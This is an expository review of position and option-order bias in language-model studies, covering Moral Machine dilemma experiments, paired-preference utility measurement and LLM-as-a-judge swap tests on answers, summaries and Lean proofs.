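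Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, presented the task as text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model. In "Case 1" of one scenario, the car continues ahead and kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal. In "Case 2", it swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model has to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". A program generated 50,000 such scenarios, but Takemoto tested GPT-4 on only 10,000 because of the cost.

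This scenario sets the old against the young, but also pedestrians against passengers and lawbreakers against people who have broken no law. A single choice therefore can't show which difference mattered. Takemoto used a statistic called the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which for age is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

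averaged over all the other features. If a model spares the young in 70% of the scenarios that set young against old, its AMCE for age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. This measures a preference for the young only if the young are equally likely to appear in either case.

Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Llama 2 also favoured passengers and people of high status, and slightly favoured men and lawbreakers. The other three models slightly favoured unfit people over athletes, whereas people favour athletes.

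### The same stories with new labels

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first repeated the Llama 2 experiment exactly. The model gave a usable answer in about 80% of the 50,000 scenarios, choosing "Case 1" in 53% of those and "Case 2" in 47%. The inferred preferences were nearly identical to Takemoto's.

They then presented the same pairs of outcomes, X and Y, in three other ways:

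| Version | Printed first | Printed second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: X | Case 2: Y |
| Relabelled | Case 2: X | Case 1: Y |
| Swapped | Case 1: Y | Case 2: X |
| Lettered | (A) X | (B) Y |

In the relabelled version, Llama 2 strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever that case described. In the lettered version, the model almost always answered "(B)" or declined to choose, and almost every preference inferred from its answers reversed.

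### How a favourite slot looks like a value

If the scenarios are balanced, a model that always answers "(B)" should have an AMCE of zero for every feature. For example, it should show no preference for the young, because they would be in "(B)" half the time. Yet Oh and Demberg found large effects with lettered options, which is a reason to doubt that the scenarios were balanced.

The cause was the program that generated the scenarios. Of the 8,456 scenarios that compared young and old, choosing the second option counted as sparing the young in 6,385 and the old in 2,071. A model that always chose the second option would therefore spare the young 76% of the time and have an AMCE of +0.51. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives a human value of about 0.5, so this model would appear to match human preferences on age almost exactly.

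More generally, suppose a model ignores the stories and chooses the second option with probability $c$, and the young are in the second option in a share $q$ of scenarios. Then

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = (2q - 1)(2c - 1)$$

| Share of choices for the second option | Apparent preference for the young, original scenarios | Same, balanced scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.51 | 0 |
| 64% | +0.14 | 0 |
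| 47% | −0.03 | 0 |
| 0% | −0.51 | 0 |

Species, sex, fitness, status and group size had similar imbalances of about three to one. Passengers and pedestrians each kept the same slot in all 24,831 scenarios that compared them.

Oh and Demberg also attribute Llama 2's original preferences to this flaw, but the formula only partly supports this. The model chose "Case 2" 47% of the time in the original version, which would produce an effect of only 0.03 if the lean was the same in every type of scenario. That could explain a very slight preference, but hardly a strong one such as its preference for larger groups.

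On balanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose "Case 2" in about 64% of its usable answers. In the original scenarios, that bias alone would create an apparent preference of about 0.14 for unfit people, and Ahmad and Takemoto measured about 0.1. The bias may therefore explain the preference for unfit people, one of the stranger findings of the 2024 study. It can't explain GPT-4's preference for saving more people, because the second option usually spared the smaller group and GPT-4 still had an AMCE above 0.9 for group size.

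Ahmad and Takemoto used the same prompts and scenario method for 52 models. They found that Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (+0.7) between versions. If their scenarios had the same flaw, a change in which option position the model tends to choose would be enough to cause this reversal.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the method to 75 model configurations. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21%. The paper cites Oh and Demberg only when noting that other prompts might give different numbers. Unless Takemoto had corrected the program by then, some of the improvement with size could come from larger models having less option-order bias, rather than values closer to those of humans.

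### What remained after balancing

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each group was equally likely to be in either slot, and tested eight models. Two small OLMo models chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and most of their apparent values were now close to zero. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had several clear preferences, though many differed substantially from those in the 2024 study.

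The balanced scenarios also help to separate label bias from option-order bias, because relabelling keeps each outcome in its position while swapping moves it. Mistral 7B changed its choice of outcome in 10% of scenarios after relabelling and in 78% after swapping. This fits a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that favoured the label "Case 1" would also have changed its choice after relabelling.

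To see which values were stable, they took about 1,000 scenarios for each feature in which the two groups differed only in that feature. They counted a choice as changed unless the same outcome won in the original version, in an altered version with "Case" labels and in the same altered version with letters. By this standard, a model that tossed a coin would change its choice 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B had these results:

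| The groups differ only in | Choice changed when the outcomes were swapped | Average over seven kinds of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4% | 16% |
| Number of people | 16% | 22% |
| Social status | 39% | 45% |
| Age | 73% | 59% |
| Sex | 76% | 70% |
| Fitness | 78% | 59% |

The model nearly always kept its preference for humans over pets when the options were swapped, but its choices on age, sex and fitness were about as inconsistent as random ones. As in Huang's yes-or-no dilemmas, the form of the question mattered most where the model had little preference.

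Oh and Demberg also gave the models scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one option killed a group and the other spared it. With "Case" labels, average accuracy across the prompt variations was 99% for Llama 3.1 70B and about 90% for Llama 2. These models could therefore follow the instructions, so confusion about the format does not fully explain their failures on dilemmas.

When the options were labeled with letters, Llama 2's average accuracy fell to 51%, because it kept answering "(B)" even when that option meant killing people for no reason. Printing "(B)" before "(A)" raised its accuracy to 93%, so the letter alone can't explain the errors.

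Oh and Demberg's results are too weak to support their conclusion that current language models aren't capable of complex moral reasoning. The models are all more than two years old, and the largest one kept some of its preferences. An unstable choice between a fit and an unfit person could also mean that the model gives fitness no weight, which many people would consider right.

### Two ways of recording a choice that flips

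Asking each question with the options in both orders would have prevented the false values in the 2024 study, but researchers then have to decide how to treat conflicting answers. Two projects that measure models' values through paired choices handle this differently.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, average each model's answers over both orders of the options. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, so the pair counts as a 50–50 preference. The researchers then fit a statistical model that gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much the language model values it.

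Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B". When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. When the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". These effects were rarer in larger models.

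They also found that averaging the two orders made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. This is weaker evidence than the car example, because averaging cancels a constant pull towards "A" whatever causes it. Even the car example shows only that the pull determines the answer when the model has little preference. An ordinary bias would have the same effect, even if the model weren't using "A" to express anything.

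In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), models judge which of two responses better fits a set of principles, such as one for "universal kindness". The judge sees the responses in both orders and can declare a tie. If it picks a different response in each order, Chang and colleagues replace both answers with a tie. If it picks a response in one order and declares a tie in the other, they leave both answers as they are.

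A separate test without the tie option measured how often five judges picked the response shown first in both orders (primacy) or the one shown second in both (recency). The study also tested whether it helped to have the judge write a reflection on each response before comparing them.

| Judge | Primacy / recency, no reflection | Primacy / recency, with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% / 40% | 2% / 26% |
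| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% / 7% | 5% / 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% / 18% | 13% / 2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42% / 3% | 24% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% / 4% | 17% / 2% |

The primacy and recency percentages add up to the flip rate, and primacy minus recency is the bias of a flip pair. Reflection reduced the average flip rate from 32% to 21%. GPT-4o mini also flipped less often after reflection, but its 9-point bias towards the second response became an 11-point bias towards the first.

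Averaging keeps more information than recording a tie. If an outcome wins all ten times when it comes first and six times out of ten when it comes second, its average win rate of 80% still shows a preference. But both methods score a judge that always picks the first option as if it rated every pair equally good.

### Indifferent, unable to compare, or without a view

A flip can mean that the model considers two outcomes equally good. It can also mean that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning neither is better but they aren't equal. Someone might feel this way about a career in medicine and a career in music. The model might also have no view and be answering with a default.

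Philosophers often distinguish indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one option. If two careers are exactly equally good, adding $100 a year to one should settle the choice, but it probably won't if they are incomparable.

| What the flip means | One option becomes slightly better | One option becomes much better |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The model picks it | The model picks it |
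| Incomparability | The choice can still flip | The model usually picks it |
| No view | The choice still flips | The choice still flips |

GPT-4o's choices about the car suggest that it had a view, since raising or lowering the amount of money settled its choice. But the changes were too large to distinguish indifference from incomparability. A smaller change, such as from $3,000 to $3,100, would be a better test. Llama 2's answers to the lettered questions look more like having no view, because killing and sparing people differ about as much as two outcomes can. But it usually chose correctly with "Case" labels, so it could tell the outcomes apart, and the lettered format kept this from affecting its answer.

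Researchers can also let the model report no preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared lives in the same 11 countries, asking about each pair in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

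Balancing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem of forced choice, since a preference can survive the balancing and still disappear when the model is allowed to decline. The forced preferences may still be meaningful. GPT-4o could have a slight lean that appears only when it must choose, or training could have taught it that "No preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives. A model can also pick a neutral midpoint by default.

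Models may also fail to mention that two options are incomparable, even when they could recognise it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models sets of preferences and asked them to compare pairs of options that those preferences left unranked. In free answers, GPT-5.2 reliably acknowledged that the options were incomparable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. All four models were nearly perfect when incomparability was one of the answer choices. These were logic problems about stated preferences, though, so they don't show that a model would recognise incomparability in its own moral judgments.

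Another possibility is that a model has several preference rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice, presenting each pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, which no single ranking of the three allows. Such inconsistencies remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so order effects can't explain all of them.

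One proposal is that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. A statistical method based on this idea found about one ranking of the Moral Machine characters in Gemma 4 31B and nearly five, the maximum it allowed, in DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it also found several rankings of US cities by population for the same DeepSeek model. Some of these put Denver third and another put it 41st, when it is 19th. The extra city rankings reflect confusion about a fact, so finding several moral rankings doesn't show that a model holds several moral outlooks.

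If a model ranks the outcomes differently from one answer to the next, its choice can change when the options are reordered even if the order has no effect. Repeating the question in the same order shows how often the choice changes without reordering.

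## Judging which of two similar answers is better

When an LLM judge compares two answers to an ordinary request, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii or solving a sum, one is often better in a way that an outsider could check. Researchers can therefore test whether judges rely on the order of the answers mainly when the two are close in quality. If so, order would be a default for hard cases, as it is for survey respondents.

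### The swap test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that later studies have built on. The judge receives instructions to be impartial and to consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, followed by the user's question, the answer of "Assistant A" and then the answer of "Assistant B". The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie.

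The swap test runs this prompt twice, in separate conversations, with answers X and Y in opposite places:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins in both orders |
| B | A | Y wins in both orders |
| A | A | Flip, primacy |
| B | B | Flip, recency |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
| Tie | A or B | Tie in one order only |

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions, so the answers in each pair were very similar. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. All three models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

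When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its lean towards the first answer disappeared, so much of that lean was bias towards the label "Assistant A". The original prompt already told the judge to avoid position bias. A shorter prompt without this and some other instructions lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

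A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Verdicts were consistent on 86% of pairs about mathematics and only 36% about the humanities. But in a separate test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments.

### Fifteen judges and three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the swap test on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They took answers from about 40 models to the MT-Bench questions and to DevBench, a set of software design tasks, and compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline. They used three measures:

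- **Repetition stability** is the average share of the most common verdict when the judge sees an identical prompt three times.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** is the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (every pair shows primacy) to +1 (every pair shows recency).

The formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it simplifies. If $r$ pairs show recency and $p$ show primacy, Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtract:

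$$r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the rescaled result equals the bias of a flip pair with the sign reversed. A judge that flips on every pair therefore counts as perfectly fair by this measure, as long as half of its flips favour each slot.

| Judge | MT-Bench: stability / consistency / fairness | DevBench: stability / consistency / fairness |
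|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.82 / +0.02 | 0.97 / 0.83 / −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.76 / −0.12 | 0.98 / 0.80 / −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.82 / +0.01 | 0.95 / 0.76 / +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.93 / 0.59 / +0.32 | 0.95 / 0.71 / +0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 / 0.57 / +0.18 | 0.90 / 0.23 / +0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 0.80 / −0.05 | 0.99 / 0.89 / −0.03 |

Repetition stability limits how many flips chance can explain. With three runs of each prompt, GPT-4's stability of 0.97 means that two identical runs disagree at most 6% of the time. Swapping the answers changed its outcome on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, so most of its flips came from the order. For Claude 3 Haiku, identical runs disagree at most 22% of the time and swapping changed the outcome on 43% of pairs, so chance could explain up to about half of its flips.

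The direction of the bias varied between judges and between tasks. On MT-Bench, neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-4 favored either position, but on DevBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly favored the second answer and GPT-4 mildly favored the first. The paper is inconsistent about which benchmark allowed ties, so some of these differences could come from the answer format.

### How much the quality gap explains

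Shi and colleagues' main finding is that judges change their verdict more often when the order is swapped if the two answers are close in quality, while the length of the answers hardly matters. In their regression on the MT-Bench data, leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, leaving out the judge's identity increased it by about as much, and leaving out answer length increased it by only 0.1%. In surveys of people, by contrast, longer questions went with larger order effects. But the regression used average lengths, so it could have missed an effect of unusually long answers to individual questions.

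The quality gap is harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues computed it from the judges' own verdicts. Let $W$ be the share of pairs that a candidate model wins in both orders, $L$ the share it loses in both, $T$ the share of consistent ties and $I$ the share of inconsistent pairs. The formula counts every inconsistent pair as a tie, so the candidate's win rate is $W + (T + I)/2$. The gap is the distance of this win rate from one half:

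$$\text{gap} = \left|W + \frac{T+I}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|W-L|}{2}$$

Position consistency is $1 - I$, which equals $W + L + T$. It is therefore at least $|W - L|$, which is twice the gap. For any judge, consistency must be at least 80% when the gap is 0.4, and 100% when the gap is 0.5, the largest possible value.

Suppose two judges compare the same pairs of answers. The first is never affected by order and prefers the candidate in 90% of pairs, which gives a gap of 0.40. The second agrees with the first on half the pairs and always picks whichever answer comes first on the other half. It has $W = 0.45$ and $L = 0.05$, so the gap is only 0.20. The second judge's flips make the answers look closer in quality.

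Part of the link between small gaps and inconsistent judgments is arithmetic. But a small gap is compatible with any level of consistency, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the judges were inconsistent there. Testing for other causes requires a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on the judge's flips.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate reward model's scores confirmed that they were closer in quality. The hard set resembles the comparisons developers need when they train a model on its own attempts.

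All 13 general-purpose judges were less consistent on the hard set than on the easy set. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14% to 44% for GPT-5 Chat and from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o mini. Making GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer helped only a little. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they varied which models were compared. Verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of pairs when GPT-3.5 was compared with Claude v1, which performed similarly, and on 98.8% when it was compared with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

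Closeness therefore increases inconsistency, but Feng and colleagues' measure doesn't separate order effects from chance, and close pairs should also produce more random changes. They also tested 20 graduate-level researchers, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement and aren't a fair benchmark for a single judge.

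Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, removed randomness from four small open-weight judges by making them always choose the most probable next token. Repeating a prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the order of the answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge, so the order must have caused those changes.

They also compared the verdicts with reference answers. A judge that picks a different winner when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so accuracy near 50% on those pairs is almost guaranteed. Accuracy on the pairs where the winner stayed the same is more useful, and it was only 60% to 69%.

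### The favoured slot depends on the layout

The most detailed study of close pairs is *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026), in which four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Having the models revise each summary to about a tenth of the article's length reduced this to 57%.

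Four judges compared every pair of summaries of each article in both orders, 1,200 pairs per judge. They did this once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. Under forced choice, the flip rate ranged from 24% to 53%. In the table, bias is primacy minus recency, in percentage points.

| Judge | Article first: primacy / recency | Bias | Summaries first: primacy / recency | Bias |
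|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | +51 | 7.2% / 25.5% | −18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | −7 | 10.2% / 35.8% | −26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | +4 | 8.4% / 40.2% | −32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% / 5.9% | +13 | 11.3% / 12.3% | −1 |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, meaning the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. The exception was GPT-4o mini with the article first.

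Two of the seven differences are too small to mean much, especially since GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B changed 11% to 15% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated identical prompts. The shift between layouts is stronger evidence, because moving the article below the summaries pushed all four judges towards the second summary by 14 to 70 points.

It is less certain that closeness to the article is the cause, because the summary next to the article is also the middle one of the three texts in the prompt. Putting unrelated text between the article and the summaries could separate the two explanations.

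Either way, the result counts against a general "first option" default. A judge that settled for the first acceptable answer, as a tired survey respondent does, would favour the first summary wherever the article was placed. With the same summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first in one layout and clearly favoured the second in the other. A developer who measured the bias in one layout and used that measurement to correct results from the other would make the bias worse.

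The early evidence of primacy may also be partly a layout effect, because the MT-Bench prompt puts the user's question directly above the first answer. But judges don't always favour the answer nearest the question. When Shi and colleagues used the same prompt, all three Claude 3 judges leaned towards the second answer. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a strong lean towards the last slot in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on another set of summaries, so the direction of the bias varies across these results.

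### Allowing ties and adding reflection

Judges can pick a winner even when their own scores for the two answers are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 tasks, one answer at a time. The average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the models picked winners when they compared the answers directly. Most answers scored above 9, though, so the scores had little room to differ.

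Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" as a third verdict so that judges didn't have to pick a winner. This change alone increased order disagreement in six of the eight settings. They count a pair as order disagreement if the judge picks the same slot in both orders or answers "Equal" in only one. For GPT-5 mini with the article first, flips between winners fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% the judge now answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

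The option worked better when combined with reflection, a step adapted from EigenBench. Both answer orders use the same reflections, so the order can affect only the final comparison. The judge was also asked for separate verdicts on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency.

The table gives order disagreement in percent, with the article-first layout before the slash and the summaries-first layout after it. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the same summary won in both orders when the judge had the "Equal" option and reflection.

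| Judge | Overall quality, forced choice | By criterion, forced choice | By criterion, "Equal" only | By criterion, reflection only | By criterion, both | Same winner, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28 / 46 | 74 / 82 | 45 / 61 | 62 / 63 | 36 / 36 | 13 / 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27 / 49 | 40 / 50 | 32 / 53 | 27 / 35 | 18 / 28 | 15 / 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 / 24 | 33 / 34 | 19 / 22 | 41 / 39 | 11 / 12 | 25 / 24 |
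| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53 / 33 | 40 / 38 | 36 / 48 | 45 / 31 | 18 / 13 | 23 / 29 |

The combination cut order disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with forced choice by criterion. That baseline makes the improvement look larger, because asking about separate criteria had itself increased disagreement in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the simple question about overall quality, the reduction was smaller in most settings, and disagreement rose from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o mini with the article first.

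The drawback of letting judges answer "Equal" is that they seldom pick a winner. The same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 47% to 76% when the judges had to choose on overall quality. In 51% to 67% of comparisons, the judge answered "Equal" both times, despite an instruction to use ties sparingly. The study had no human ratings, so it is unclear how many of these pairs were equally good.

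A judge that always answered "Equal" would have no order disagreement but would be useless. When GPT-4o mini named a winner in both orders, it still picked the same slot rather than the same summary 42% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. The combination made this judge decide less often without making its decisions much more reliable. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the same rate was 7% to 21%, so their remaining verdicts are much more useful.

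A few reliable verdicts may be enough to rank four summarisers over hundreds of articles, but not to determine which of two particular summaries is better.

### Is position a fallback?

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when two answers are too similar in quality to separate. This fits the finding that verdicts on close pairs flip more often when the order of the answers is swapped, but it fits less clearly with their own comparison of flipped and stable pairs.

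Pairs of summaries on which the judge's choice flipped when the order was swapped were barely more alike than pairs on which it stayed the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868. For similarity in sentence structure, the averages were 0.375 and 0.371. A larger difference would be expected if judges rely on position when two summaries are hard to separate. The researchers argue that almost all the pairs were close once the summaries had the same length, so there was no separate group of hard pairs.

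That can't be the full explanation, because the judges did have some basis for choosing in many pairs. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries of the same article in which every pair had a consistent winner. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which summary A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Picking winners at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets.

A more likely explanation is that similarity is a poor measure of how much two answers differ in quality. Two summaries can be identical except for one false number that makes one of them clearly worse. The results also varied by setting. In the three settings with the highest flip rates, flipped pairs were more similar than stable ones by about 0.02, roughly twice the overall difference. In three of the other settings, flipped pairs were slightly less similar than stable ones.

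The results for separate criteria support a narrower version of the fallback idea. With both the "Equal" option and reflection, median order disagreement was 43% on informativeness and 4% on fluency. Judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent. Position had the most influence on informativeness, where judges had to weigh one set of facts against another. The order effect seems to come more from difficulty comparing two different things than from indifference between two equal ones.

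DeepSeek-V3.1's answers about overall quality don't fit well with the idea that judges fall back on position only because they can't call a tie. If that were the reason, it should have started calling ties when given the option. With the article first, it answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, and offering the option raised its flip rate from 53% to 70%. It often answered "Equal" when judging by criterion, so the wording of the question may matter as much as how close the summaries are.

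If judges rely on position when they are unsure, signs of low confidence should also predict which pairs will flip. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from the first verdict alone, using the judge's stated confidence, the margin between the two possible verdicts, the length of the answers and which answer the judge chose. Their method rated a randomly chosen flipped pair as more likely to flip than a randomly chosen stable pair 78% of the time for Qwen3-8B (chance would be 50%), but only 51% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

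Predictions from the models' internal activations were better, at 85% and 62%. The activations therefore contain information about upcoming flips that the confidence measures miss, but that information may not be about uncertainty. A direct test would have to make the judge uncertain on purpose, for example by withholding the article.

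## Judging with the evidence removed or the subject too hard

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, deliberately made models uncertain. They took 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a passage containing the answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. Five models chose between the correct and the wrong answer, labelled A and B, first with the passage and then without it. In a third condition, the models got no passage and two answers irrelevant to the question, so they had no good reason to prefer either.

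The researchers added two sets of subjective comparisons. One has 14,346 pairs of long answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which people rated the answers. The other has 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the person who started the thread and the other, though similar, had not. The models saw the two replies but not the original post.

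The model judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which it chose the better answer when that answer came first and when it came second, with the difference in brackets. Where both answers were irrelevant, one of them was counted as the better answer.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
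| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 / 84.6 (+9.4) | 66.2 / 28.8 (+37.4) | 64.8 / 10.8 (+54.0) | 83.7 / 37.2 (+46.5) | 41.1 / 75.8 (−34.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8 / 90.7 (+1.1) | 69.5 / 66.2 (+3.3) | 41.1 / 59.0 (−17.9) | 73.6 / 56.3 (+17.3) | 30.2 / 82.3 (−52.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9 (+2.1) | 76.5 / 61.2 (+15.3) | 61.6 / 26.2 (+35.4) | 79.1 / 49.0 (+30.1) | 32.1 / 80.8 (−48.7) |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3 (+1.7) | 69.3 / 76.2 (−6.9) | 25.6 / 52.2 (−26.6) | 64.9 / 69.6 (−4.7) | 47.0 / 76.6 (−29.6) |
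| Phi-4 14B | 92.3 / 91.2 (+1.1) | 63.7 / 76.1 (−12.4) | 70.5 / 28.8 (+41.7) | 78.8 / 50.5 (+28.3) | 17.8 / 82.0 (−64.2) |

Labruna and colleagues use Shi and colleagues' fairness score and the usual consistency measure, but they plot both as bars without printing the values. The difference in brackets is the bias of a flip pair, which measures much the same thing as the fairness score and also limits how high consistency can be. If Llama chose an answer 54 percentage points more often when it came first, its choice must have changed on at least 54% of pairs. Llama was therefore consistent on at most 46% of the irrelevant pairs and at most 91% of the pairs with the passage.

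### Growth, but not shown to be exponential

The average bias of the five models, ignoring direction, was 3 points with the passage, 15 without it and 35 with irrelevant answers. Labruna and colleagues conclude that positional bias "grows exponentially" with uncertainty. The growth is clear, but they didn't fit a curve, and three conditions called low, medium and high are not enough to fit one. On an exponential curve, each equal step in uncertainty multiplies the bias by the same factor. Here the bias rose about fivefold and then a little more than twofold, and nobody knows whether the two steps were equal. The bias also can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed 100 points.

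Their fairness score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a model favors the first or the second answer. Three of the five models switched the position they favored as the questions became harder. Phi-4 leaned slightly towards the first answer with the passage, towards the second without it, and strongly towards the first when both answers were irrelevant.

The subjective comparisons show the same thing. Averaged over both orders, the models picked the better WebGPT answer about 64% of the time and the more persuasive Reddit reply about 57% of the time, so they found both tasks hard. Yet four of the five leaned towards the first WebGPT answer, and all five leaned towards the second Reddit reply. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models have learned from online discussions that a strong argument often comes after a weaker one, as a rebuttal. The Reddit prompt also had different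 instructions and used the labels "Message 1" and "Message 2", so the format could be the cause instead. Either way, these models don't favour the same position whenever they are unsure.

Models also often failed to give a usable answer when the options were irrelevant. Llama gave about 1,900 unusable answers and Gemini 2 about 1,700, although the prompt told them to pick the more plausible option even if neither was correct. With the passage, no model gave more than 37 in either order. Labruna and colleagues take the unusable answers as a sign that models often reject both options, and recommend offering "neither" as a choice.

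### Proofs that a computer can check

Withholding a passage makes a question unanswerable for almost any judge. A subject can also be too hard for one judge but manageable for another. Mathematical proofs are a good way to study this because a computer can check which proof is correct. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The judge receives an olympiad-level theorem and two attempted proofs, and must choose the better one.

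The benchmark has 250 pairs, 50 for each of five kinds of wrong proof. One kind is a correct proof with one small change, such as a reference to the wrong assumption. Another is a wrong proof with comments that defend it, a third contains mistakes typical of language models, and a fourth is a long, elaborate argument that fails. The last kind is Python code in place of a Lean proof, which a judge can reject without knowing any mathematics.

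| Judge | Right when correct proof is first | Right when it is second | Right in both orders | Right when grading each proof alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 62.8% | 45.7% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 44.0% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 32.0% | 18.9% |
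| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 13.7% |

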